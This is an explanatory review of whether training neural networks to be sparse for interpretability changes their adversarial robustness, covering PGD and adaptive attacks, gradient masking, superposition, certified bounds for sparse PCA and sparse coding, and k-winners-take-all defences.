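# Does training neural networks to be sparse for interpretability change their adversarial robustness?

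## Sparsity, interpretability and adversarial examples

A neural network is sparse when most values of some quantity inside it, such as its weights or its units' outputs on a given input, are exactly zero. Interpretability researchers try to work out what networks compute internally, and they train networks to be sparse so that there are fewer parts to trace. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly in a way chosen to cause an error.

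If sparse networks also resist adversarial attacks better, developers can improve interpretability and robustness together. If they resist attacks worse, developers have to decide how much robustness to give up for interpretability. Or sparsity may only interfere with the attacks that researchers use for testing, so that a sparse network scores well but remains just as easy to fool by other means.

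### Adversarial examples and the standard attack

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an image classifier f as an altered image x′ that lies within a small distance of the original image x and that f misclassifies. This definition assumes that x′ still shows the same thing as x, so that the true class y is unchanged. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Tests of defences usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its weights.

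"Small distance" needs a number. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each image is a list of 3,072 values (three colours per pixel), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two ways of limiting the attacker are common:

- An ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") limit caps the change to any single value. The usual cap on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, or about 3% of the range.
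- An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual cap on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

Scores under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits are not interchangeable. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ limit allows produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 cap. Consistent with this, the average network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, correctly classifies 76.36% of test images under the ℓ2 limit and 53.44% under the ℓ∞ limit, according to figures compiled by Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*.

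The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the same calculus as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Under the ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Add a small random change δ to the image, within the limit.
2. Compute the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, and then its gradient with respect to the input: how fast the loss would rise if each value rose a little.
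3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original, and any value that has left the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Each round replaces δ with Proj(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y))), where Proj pulls the perturbation back within the limit, as in step 4. Under an ℓ2 limit, the step uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length instead of its sign. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 10 rounds with a step of 2/255 to generate examples during training, and 40 rounds for much of their testing.

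Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. It is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under that limit, because PGD can miss errors that exist near an image. A better attack can lower the measured figure toward the true one.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD uses gradients to search for adversarial examples, so it can fail when the gradients are uninformative. If a network's first layer rounds every input value to one decimal place, a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing after rounding. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD never moves from its starting point, even though images that fool the network still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can also happen when the loss fluctuates sharply over short distances, because the slope at one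 point then gives no information about the loss a short step away.

Sparse networks deserve particular suspicion on this score. Many methods of making activations sparse involve a hard choice about which units to keep, and a hard choice produces jumps: a unit with a large output can drop to zero the moment a rival overtakes it. One such method, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and zeroes the rest, is by Tramèr and colleagues' account a deliberate attempt to mask gradients. (The ordinary ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, also produces zeros, but it does so without a jump.)

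Attackers have two standard remedies. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles layers with useless gradients. The attacker runs the network forwards unchanged, then replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function of similar shape when computing gradients backwards. For the rounding layer above, the identity function g(x) = x would work, since rounding to one decimal place barely alters its input. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles networks with random components, where a single gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker computes the gradient for each of n independent draws and follows the average, (1/n) Σ ∇f_r(x), where r is the random draw. Neither remedy gives the attacker an unfair advantage, because the substitution and averaging only guide the search, and the final image must still fool the real network.

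Someone still has to adapt these general tools to each defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them, although the defences' inventors had already tried some form of adaptive attack on nearly all of them. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without reworking it for their own, even though the tools for better testing already existed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

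Most recent papers report results on a test called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a fixed set of four attacks: two refinements of PGD with different loss functions, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients; it tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It has less information than PGD, so if it finds errors that PGD missed, the gradients were probably misleading. But AutoAttack isn't tailored to any particular defence, so a good score is weaker evidence of robustness for an unusual network, which a sparse one often is, than for a conventional one.

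### Why interpretability researchers want sparsity

Three parts of a network can be sparse, and the attraction is slightly different for each.

*Activation sparsity* means that only a few units in a layer are non-zero on any one input. A person can then describe the layer's response by listing those units, and researchers hope that each one stands for one recognisable thing.

*Weight sparsity* means that most of the weights connecting units are exactly zero. Each unit receives input from few others, so the circuit for a task (the part of the network that carries it out) can be small enough to draw on a page, as with the weight-sparse transformers discussed in a later section.

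*Sparse attention* concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token normally draws on every other token, and attention weights set how much. If most of these weights are exactly zero, a person can read the remaining ones to see which tokens influenced which.

Sparsity improves interpretability, but only partially. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an activation function that makes the units in a layer compete. More units came to have a single meaning, but the losing units still mixed many features at low strength, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again. *Toward Transparent AI*, an older survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), cites studies in which pruning weights or making attention sparse simplified the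 relationships between neurons but did not make individual neurons easier to understand. So if sparse weights change a network's robustness, we cannot assume that cleaner features are the reason.

### Superposition, and two opposite uses of "sparse"

The main theoretical link between interpretability and robustness is superposition, which occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the presence of a dog's snout. On the usual account, each feature i has a direction W_i in the space of a layer's activations, and the layer's state is the sum Σ x_i W_i, where x_i is how strongly the feature is present. A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular,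 of which there are vastly more.

The price is interference. To read feature i, a later layer can take the dot product of the state with W_i, which gives

x_i (W_i · W_i) + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (W_i · W_j).

The first term is the wanted signal. The second is leakage from every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular. Superposition makes a network harder to interpret because single neurons then respond to unrelated things. It might also make the network easier to attack. Räuker and colleagues cite work in which attacks exploited such neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary evidence of a connection between superposition and adversarial examples.

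In that paper, "sparse" describes features that are often absent from the data, not the network itself, which can cause confusion. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so about 31% of one feature's strength shows up in the reading of the next.

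Training tends to make rare features overlap because interference does harm mainly when two overlapping features are active at once, which seldom happens if both are rare. If each feature is independently present in half of all inputs, a given pair occurs together in a quarter of them. If each is present in a tenth, the pair occurs together in only one input in a hundred.

*Feature sparsity* is a property of the data and encourages superposition, whereas researchers often impose sparsity on a network's activations, weights or attention to reduce superposition. If superposition makes networks fragile, sparse data should make them more fragile, and imposed sparsity that succeeds in reducing superposition should make them more robust. Applying a toy model's finding that "more sparsity brings more vulnerability" to a network with pruned weights would therefore reverse the conclusion. Confusingly,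 Barez and colleagues class the competing-units method as "feature-sparse training", although it changes the network and not the data.

In sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "sparse" has yet another meaning. An SAE is a second network, trained separately on the activations of the first. It expands each activation vector into a much longer list of learned features, almost all of them zero on a given input, and then reconstructs the original vector from the few that remain. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained SAEs that kept only the 8, 16 or 32 strongest features per input. A low reconstruction error suggests that the activations separate easily into distinct features. This sparsity is a property of the SAE's description of the activations, so fitting an SAE and inspecting its output doesn't change the original network's predictions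 or robustness.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training is the defence against which any claim for sparsity should be measured. At each step, the trainer runs PGD on the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Formally, the trainer minimises the average of max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over the weights θ, where the inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation δ within the allowed limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten rounds of PGD takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

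Adversarial training makes networks much more robust than ordinary training does. On RobustBench, under the 8/255 perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The version of adversarial training that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 reaches 44.04%. The top-ranked network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.71%; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

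At least one result off the leaderboard is a little higher. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, also with adversarial training, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. RobustBench excludes randomised defences on the ground that they often only make gradient attacks harder. Huang and colleagues note that the deterministic networks on the leaderboard depend on adversarial training for their robustness.

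Adversarial robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks with conventionally trained ones of the same or the nearest available architecture and found that the leaderboard networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. A robust accuracy of 100% is also not a sensible target. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training, and in a small study they found that humans also scored about 90% on the same attacked images. Roughly a tenth of those images no longer looked like what their labels said, so the assumption that an attack leaves the true class unchanged holds for only about 90% of images at 8/255.

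In experiments on sparsity, two networks trained without adversarial training may both score near zero at 8/255, so an experimenter who wants to see any difference between them has to use a smaller limit or a weaker attack. A difference found that way can be real, but it only shows which of two fragile networks fails first, which is far from showing that sparsity is a defence.

### Three possible answers and how to tell them apart

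Evidence that sparsity supports robustness would be a pair of networks with matching architecture, data and training, where the sparser one has higher robust accuracy under attacks designed to account for its sparse layers. The evidence would be stronger if the effect grew with sparsity, and stronger still if adjusting the supposed cause, such as the amount of superposition, changed robustness accordingly.

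If sparsity trades off against robustness, the sparser network would score lower under the same attack. The main check is accuracy on unaltered images, because robust accuracy can't exceed it. A network that lost ten points of accuracy on these images when most of its weights went to zero may look less robust for that reason alone. Gradient masking is a smaller concern here, because it would raise the sparser network's score rather than lower it.

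*Sparsity only appears to support robustness.* A sign of this is that the advantage shrinks or vanishes when the same network faces a different attack. RobustBench includes a clear example in MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained networks. It flattens small variations of each feature around its mean, so that the centred features become sparse. MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack scores of several leading networks, but the gains shrank or vanished under attacks that use a smooth substitute on the backward pass (BPDA). The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, RobustBench's harder dataset with 100 classes.

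| Adversarially trained network | Robust accuracy as it was | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the gain of one to two points disappears, and the sparsified network scores slightly below the one it was meant to improve. Despite this correction, Bunzel, who ranks networks by AutoAttack score, still lists the first of the three as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%.

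## What the mathematics predicts

When an attack fails, as the first attacks on MeanSparse did, the cause may be a weak attack rather than a robust network. A proof can cover every perturbation within a limit, so gradient masking cannot distort it. Researchers call the proven limit a certificate. It is a distance around one particular input within which no change can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under PGD is an upper bound. However, certificates come from simplified models, and they apply to a real network only as far as the models' assumptions hold for it.

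### Linear classifiers: few large weights or many small ones

A linear classifier gives each input value x_i a weight w_i, computes the score w · x + b, and predicts the sign of the score. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the margin m = y(w · x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ w_i δ_i. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit ε does the most damage by shifting every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the margin by ε Σ|w_i| = ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit ε does the most damage by moving the input along the weight vector, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. This is called the dual-norm argument because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is its own dual.

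Two linear classifiers each have 100 inputs and a weight vector with an ℓ2 norm of one. The dense classifier has 100 weights of 0.1, so its ℓ1 norm is 10. The sparse classifier has four weights of 0.5 and 96 zeros, so its ℓ1 norm is 2. At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can reduce the dense classifier's margin by 0.314 and the sparse one's by 0.063, a fifth as much. The sparse classifier has no advantage against an ℓ2 attacker, who can reduce both margins by 0.5 at a limit of 0.5.

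The sparse classifier may also start with a smaller margin, because it ignores 96 inputs that might have been informative. If input i leans toward the true class by an amount c_i, the starting margin is Σ w_i c_i. The attacker can't change the prediction unless the attack limit exceeds this margin divided by the relevant norm. The table shows this threshold when all inputs are equally informative and when the four inputs the sparse classifier uses are more informative than the rest.

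| Lean toward the true class | Classifier | Starting margin | Safe ℓ∞ limit | Safe ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in all 100 inputs | Dense | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 in all 100 inputs | Sparse | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 in four inputs, 0.05 in the rest | Dense | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 in four inputs, 0.05 in the rest | Sparse | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When all inputs are equally informative, sparsity does not raise the safe ℓ∞ limit and makes the safe ℓ2 limit five times smaller. When a few inputs are much more informative than the others, sparsity more than triples the safe ℓ∞ limit but still lowers the ℓ2 limit somewhat. In general, the safe ℓ∞ limit is a weighted average of the leans c_i, so it is highest when all the weight is on the most informative input. The best weights against an ℓ2 attacker are proportional to the leans, so they are sparse only if the useful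 information is concentrated in a few inputs.

Real inputs are also noisy, and a classifier that averages over many of them cancels some of the noise. If each input in the first case carries independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the dense classifier misclassifies about 2% of unaltered examples and the sparse one about 34%. The classifier that looks best under ℓ∞ attacks can therefore be inaccurate even without an attack.

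### Sparse principal components

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) applies the dual-norm argument to a preprocessing step. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces an image with a shorter list of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the pixels, and the weights are chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA does the same but forces most of the weights to zero. Both methods multiply the image x by a fixed matrix P, and a classifier then takes Px as its input.

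If that classifier is linear with weights u, the whole system is one linear classifier with pixel weights Pᵀu. The certified limits are therefore m/‖Pᵀu‖₁ against an ℓ∞ attacker and m/‖Pᵀu‖₂ against an ℓ2 attacker. With several classes, the same condition must hold for the difference between the winning class's weights and each rival's. A non-linear classifier has only a looser bound. If a change of size t in Px changes the output by at most L·t, then an input perturbation changes the output by at most L times the largest change it can cause in Px.

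Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in P shrink both ‖Pᵀu‖₁ and ‖Pᵀu‖₂, but the ℓ2 claim doesn't follow from their definitions. Ordinary and sparse PCA both give every component an ℓ2 norm of one. Ordinary PCA also makes the components perpendicular, so ‖Pᵀu‖₂ equals ‖u‖₂. Sparse components need not be perpendicular, and when they aren't, ‖Pᵀu‖₂ is larger than ‖u‖₂ for some u. It is never smaller when u selects a single component.

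The ℓ1 half is sounder, at least for a single component. A component spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a small digit image has an ℓ1 norm of 28. One that uses 5% of the pixels, about 39, has a norm of at most 6.3. But a classifier combines many components. A hundred of them with 39 weights each supply about five weights per pixel, so the combined pixel weights Pᵀu could still be dense. Whether they are depends on the data and what the classifier learns.

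The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a two-class task (airplane or frog) made from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Steunou and colleagues kept 100 to 200 components, with about 5% of the weights non-zero for sparse PCA on MNIST, and trained a small non-linear network with two hidden layers on top. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. Under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step of the full permitted size, they came apart on MNIST:

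- At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA.
- At 0.2, ordinary PCA was close to random guessing, while sparse PCA still gave about 70%.

The gap was wider under two stronger attacks, PGD with 40 steps and a 20-step variant with momentum. The pattern was the same on the airplane-or-frog task, with lower accuracies. Under Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image, sparse PCA had only a slight advantage on that task.

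Nobody designed an attack specifically against sparse PCA here, but this matters less than it would for most sparse defences. Multiplication by P is smooth and has an exact gradient, so PGD can use that gradient directly and BPDA is unnecessary. The ℓ2 results are harder to interpret because the ℓ2 limits covered the same range as the ℓ∞ limits, from 0.01 to 0.20, which made the ℓ2 attacks far weaker. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.20 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.20, which is a change of ℓ2 length 5.6. Sparse PCA had a smaller advantage under the ℓ2 attacks, as the dual-norm argument predicts, but an attack that barely hurts either version would also leave a small gap.

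The certificates don't cover the networks in these experiments, since those were non-linear. Steunou and colleagues also acknowledge that sparsity enlarges the certified limit only for a given margin and doesn't guarantee the margin, though they report that margins stayed competitive in practice. The experiments are decent evidence that sparse preprocessing helped two small networks under ℓ∞ attacks, but they don't establish whether smaller ℓ1 norms were the reason. Neither version had adversarial training.

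### Sparse codes and the distance to switching on

The mathematics of sparse coding differs from that of sparse PCA because sparse coding puts the zeros in the activations rather than the weights, and an attacker may be able to change which activations are zero.

A sparse coder has a dictionary D of p patterns, called atoms, each a vector of length one. It describes an input x as a combination of a few atoms by choosing the code z that minimises

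½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large codes and pushes most entries to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code. (A sparse autoencoder has a similar purpose, but computes its code in one pass instead of solving this problem for each input.) A linear classifier then takes z as its input.

At the minimum, the dot product of each active atom with the residual x − Dz is λ or −λ, and that of each inactive atom lies between these values. An inactive atom's slack, λ − |D_i · (x − Dz)|, measures how far it is from switching on, and an active atom's slack is zero. The encoder gap, τ_s, is the smallest slack among the p − s atoms that remain after excluding the s atoms with the least slack. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove that all p − s of these atoms stay off under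 any perturbation whose ℓ2 length ν is less than τ_s/2.

The factor of two comes from the perturbation's two effects. It changes the input's dot product with an atom by at most ν, since atoms have length one, and it changes the reconstruction Dz by at most ν. An atom with more than 2ν of slack therefore cannot reach the threshold.

This is weaker than a promise that the set of active atoms stays the same. Some of the s atoms set aside may switch on or off. That does little harm, because a sparse code changes gradually: an atom that switches on starts from zero. Under the same condition, the whole code moves by at most ν/√(1 − η_s), where η_s measures how far any s atoms are from being mutually perpendicular. The classifier's answer is then safe as long as

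ν ≤ min{ τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c },

where ρ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up and c is the largest ℓ2 distance between two classes' weight vectors. An attacker has two ways to escape the certificate, by switching on atoms that should be off or by moving the code far enough to use up the lead.

Overlap between atoms enters the certificate through η_s. Computing η_s exactly for a given dictionary is infeasible, but it is at most (s − 1)μ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms. For a synthetic test, Sulam and colleagues used 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with μ = 0.054. With s = 15, this bound puts η_s at no more than 0.756, which cuts the second term of the certificate roughly in half. With s = 20, the bound exceeds one and gives no guarantee. Their experiments used a tighter bound, which adds up the overlaps between one atom and any group of others. Setting more atoms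 aside enlarges the gap but weakens the protection against overlap, so the best certificate balances these two effects.

The certified limits are small in practice. Slack cannot exceed λ, so the limit cannot exceed λ/2. Sulam and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with 256 atoms at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which caps the certified ℓ2 limits at 0.1 and 0.15. The theory assumes inputs of length at most one, so these caps are 10% and 15% of the length of an image scaled to length one. Against an ℓ∞ attacker who can change all 784 pixels, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.1 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.1/28 per pixel, or about 0.004 on the same scale. Raising λ raises the cap, but it also simplifies the code and reduces accuracy.

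These limits are not unusually poor for certificates, though. On 200 test images, certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a popular technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and picks the most common answer. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, whereas smoothing takes a lot and its guarantee has a small chance of failing (0.01% in this comparison). Sulam and colleagues also measured positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, so the central assumption holds for at least some real data.

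### The same idea in ordinary networks

Ordinary ReLU networks also have many zero activations. Muthukumar and Sulam's *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) examined a small MNIST network in which at most half the units in each layer were active on any test image. A ReLU unit with weights w_i and bias b_i is off when w_i · t + b_i ≤ 0, where t is the layer's input. To switch it on, a perturbation of t must have an ℓ2 length of at least |w_i · t + b_i|/‖w_i‖₂.

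If a perturbation is too small to switch on any of a network's inactive units, the network behaves exactly like a smaller one without them. The usual bound on a network's sensitivity is the product, across layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Removing the inactive units deletes rows and columns from these matrices, which can reduce each factor but never increase it, and the reductions multiply across layers. If the factor fell from 2 to 1.5 in each of three layers, the product would fall from 8 to about 3.4. Muthukumar and Sulam report improvements of two to three times in typical settings.

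The certificate is again the smaller of two quantities. The first is the size of the perturbation needed to switch on any of the deleted units, allowing for how much the earlier layers amplify it. The second is the margin divided by twice the reduced network's sensitivity, including that of its final layer. Deleting more units lowers the sensitivity, but the added units are closer to their thresholds, so the deletion is valid over a shorter distance. Muthukumar and Sulam search for the best compromise for each input. Deleting no units gives the ordinary bound that ignores sparsity, so taking the zeros into account never makes the certificate worse.

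They tested this on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, using networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. Their method gave the best certified accuracy on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN when the networks were trained with a penalty that keeps the weight vectors within a layer nearly perpendicular. Without that penalty, RecurJac, an existing method that doesn't rely on sparsity in this way, did better.

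None of this shows that training a network to have more zeros makes it more robust. The networks were not trained to be sparse, and the theorem uses whatever zeros each input happens to produce. A sparser network would get a better certificate only if the additional inactive units were well below their thresholds. One with 95% of its units off but many of them on the verge of switching on could have a worse certificate than one with 50% firmly off. Muthukumar and Sulam also bound how well robustness on training data carries over to new data, but that bound is empty when a network has many more weights than training examples, as most modern networks do. (A related bound for networks with compressible weights belongs with the pruning experiments.)

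### How far overlapping features can move a reading

The dual-norm argument also shows how much interference an attacker can cause in a layer with superposition. As before, W_j is the direction of feature j, and a later layer reads feature i through the dot product with W_i. Let W_i have length one, and write o_j = W_i · W_j for its overlap with feature j. If an attacker changes the strength of each feature j by δ_j, the reading of feature i changes by

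δ_i + Σ_{j≠i} o_j δ_j.

This is a linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the feature and a weight of o_j on every other feature. A perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most ε can move the reading by up to ε√(1 + Σ o_j²), and one with ℓ∞ norm at most ε can move it by up to ε(1 + Σ|o_j|). Without overlap, both maximums are ε.

With 50 overlaps of 0.1 each, the attacker gets 1.22ε under ℓ2 and 6ε under ℓ∞. This gap widens as the number of features grows. For features in random directions, the average squared overlap is one divided by the number of dimensions, so Σ o_j² is roughly the number of features per dimension. A layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions would give an ℓ2 attacker a factor of about 3.3 and an ℓ∞ attacker a factor of about 250. Superposition would then be a moderate weakness under ℓ2 but a severe one under ℓ∞.

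Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. A network can suppress the small interference on ordinary data with a negative bias, which keeps a unit off until its input passes a threshold. But an attacker can nudge many overlapping features, each in the direction that raises the unit's input, until it passes the threshold. The false activation then feeds into the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again. On this account, adversarial perturbations look like noise because they combine many features that share nothing except their overlap with the target feature.

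The calculation depends heavily on what the attacker's budget limits. Here it limits changes to the features' strengths, which is natural in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where the features are the inputs. If it instead limited the ℓ2 length of the change in the layer's activations, overlap would make no difference, because a reading along a unit vector can move by at most ε. An attack on an image classifier has a budget in pixels, and how many features it can move, and how far, depends on the part of the network between the pixels and the layer. The ℓ∞ figure is the better guide if small pixel changes can move thousands of features independently. If they can move features only in a few fixed combinations, the attacker may not be able to make the effects of the overlaps add up.

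### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Superposition works well on average because leakage from unrelated features tends to cancel. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of how much width this saves. Its model is a layer that stores m features along random directions in d dimensions, with exactly k features active on each input. Threshold units must then compute logical functions of the features, such as whether both members of each possible pair are active.

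When the active features are chosen at random, the interference in a single reading is of order √(k/d). Li and colleagues work out the smallest width d that suffices under two standards of success. If every output must be right with high probability, a width of about 2k log m is enough for all the pairs, given well-chosen thresholds. If the expected number of wrong outputs must shrink to zero, the width has to be about 4k log m. Both figures assume that m is vastly larger than k. The "box" and "ball" in the paper's title are shapes that describe these two standards, both of which concern random inputs.

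An adversary who sees the stored directions can activate k − 1 features whose overlaps with one reading all have the same sign, so that none cancel. Interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k. With 100 active features, a typical sum of overlaps is about 10 times a single overlap, while a sum the adversary chooses is at least 100 times. Li and colleagues prove that guaranteeing correct pairwise outputs for every possible selection takes a width of order k² log m. Up to constant factors, a layer that handles random inputs with 100 active features would have to be about 100 times wider to handle inputs the adversary chooses.

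Random testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. In one of their simulations, with 1,024 active features out of an astronomically large number, the layer made no errors in 4,096 random draws. The expected number of errors per draw was still about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because a huge number of outputs fail together on extremely rare draws. The simulation draws new directions as well as new inputs each time, so it doesn't model an attack on one fixed network, but it shows that an average-case test can find no errors even when very large failures are possible.

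The adversary in this theorem also differs from the attacker in the definition of adversarial examples. It replaces the whole set of active features, which may amount to showing the network a different image, whereas an attacker on CIFAR-10 must stay within 8/255 of a given image. The theorem therefore proves that worst-case inputs exist, but not that any of them are near an ordinary input.

Overlap between features does more damage to a network that reads them linearly, as interpretability researchers usually assume networks do, than to one that uses sparse coding. A sparse coder compares each atom with the residual, the part of the input that the active atoms don't already explain, so much of the interference is removed before it affects the reading. A linear reading is a plain dot product with nothing subtracted. The certificate for sparse coding holds for every perturbation below its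 limit, even when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. Gorton and Lewis write that compressed sensing, the theory behind recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees success only for random inputs and not for adversarial ones, which is true of many of its results but not of this certificate.

### What theory leaves to experiment

If sparse weights help because they lower the ℓ1 norm, the benefit should be larger under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks of comparable strength, and a smaller margin can cancel this benefit. Experimenters can easily check both predictions if they report results under both types of attack and the margins of the dense and sparse networks.

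Under superposition, the effect of a given kind of sparsity on robustness depends partly on whether it removes overlap between features. Pruning weights might separate features, or it might crowd the same features into fewer connections. Sparse activations could encourage overlap, as rare features in the data do. But a strict cap on how many features can be active at once would limit how many overlaps an attacker can add up. If each interfering feature overlaps by 0.1, limiting them to five instead of 50 lowers the ℓ∞ factor from 6 to 1.5.

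K-winners-take-all imposes roughly that sort of cap on a layer's units, but it switches them on and off abruptly, while the sparse-coding certificate relies on gradual switching. "Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" proves that in wide layers the resulting discontinuities are dense in the input space.

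## Winner-take-all defences re-tested by attacks designed against them

In the first tests, networks with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) looked considerably more robust than ordinary ones. A later attack showed that jumps in these networks' output had only kept PGD from finding adversarial examples, and that nearly every test image had one close by.

### How k-winners-take-all works

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed replacing every ReLU activation in a network with the function

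φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is one of the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise.

Since layers differ in size, they chose one sparsity ratio, γ, for the whole network and set k to γ times the number of values in each layer, rounded down. At a ratio of 0.1, a layer with 1,000 values keeps the top 100, so a lower ratio means a sparser network. In an image network, the values from all channels and positions in a layer are ranked together.

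Suppose a layer has two units with values 3.00 and 2.99 and keeps only the larger value (k = 1), so its output is (3.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second unit to 3.01, the output becomes (0, 3.01). If a unit in the next layer gives these two outputs weights of +1 and −1, its input changes from 3.00 to −3.01. With ReLU, both units would have stayed on, and that input would have changed only from 0.01 to −0.01.

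The jump equals the difference between the two units' outgoing weights multiplied by the value at which they cross. That crossing value is the kth largest in the layer, so a sparser layer has bigger jumps. If a layer's values follow a standard normal distribution, the crossing value is about 0.84 at a ratio of 0.2 and 1.28 at a ratio of 0.1. At 0.5 it is about zero, so k-WTA behaves much like ReLU.

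Xiao and colleagues also prove that the jumps are densely packed in a single layer with random weights and no biases. For any input and any chosen difference in direction, if the layer is wide enough, then with probability close to one, every other input that differs by at least that much has a different set of winners. Only direction matters, because multiplying the whole input by a positive constant leaves the ranking of the units unchanged. The necessary width grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of values in the input, and halving the difference in direction requires a bit more than four times the width. An attacker can therefore hardly change an input's direction in a wide layer without crossing a jump, and the gradient before a jump gives no information about what lies beyond it.

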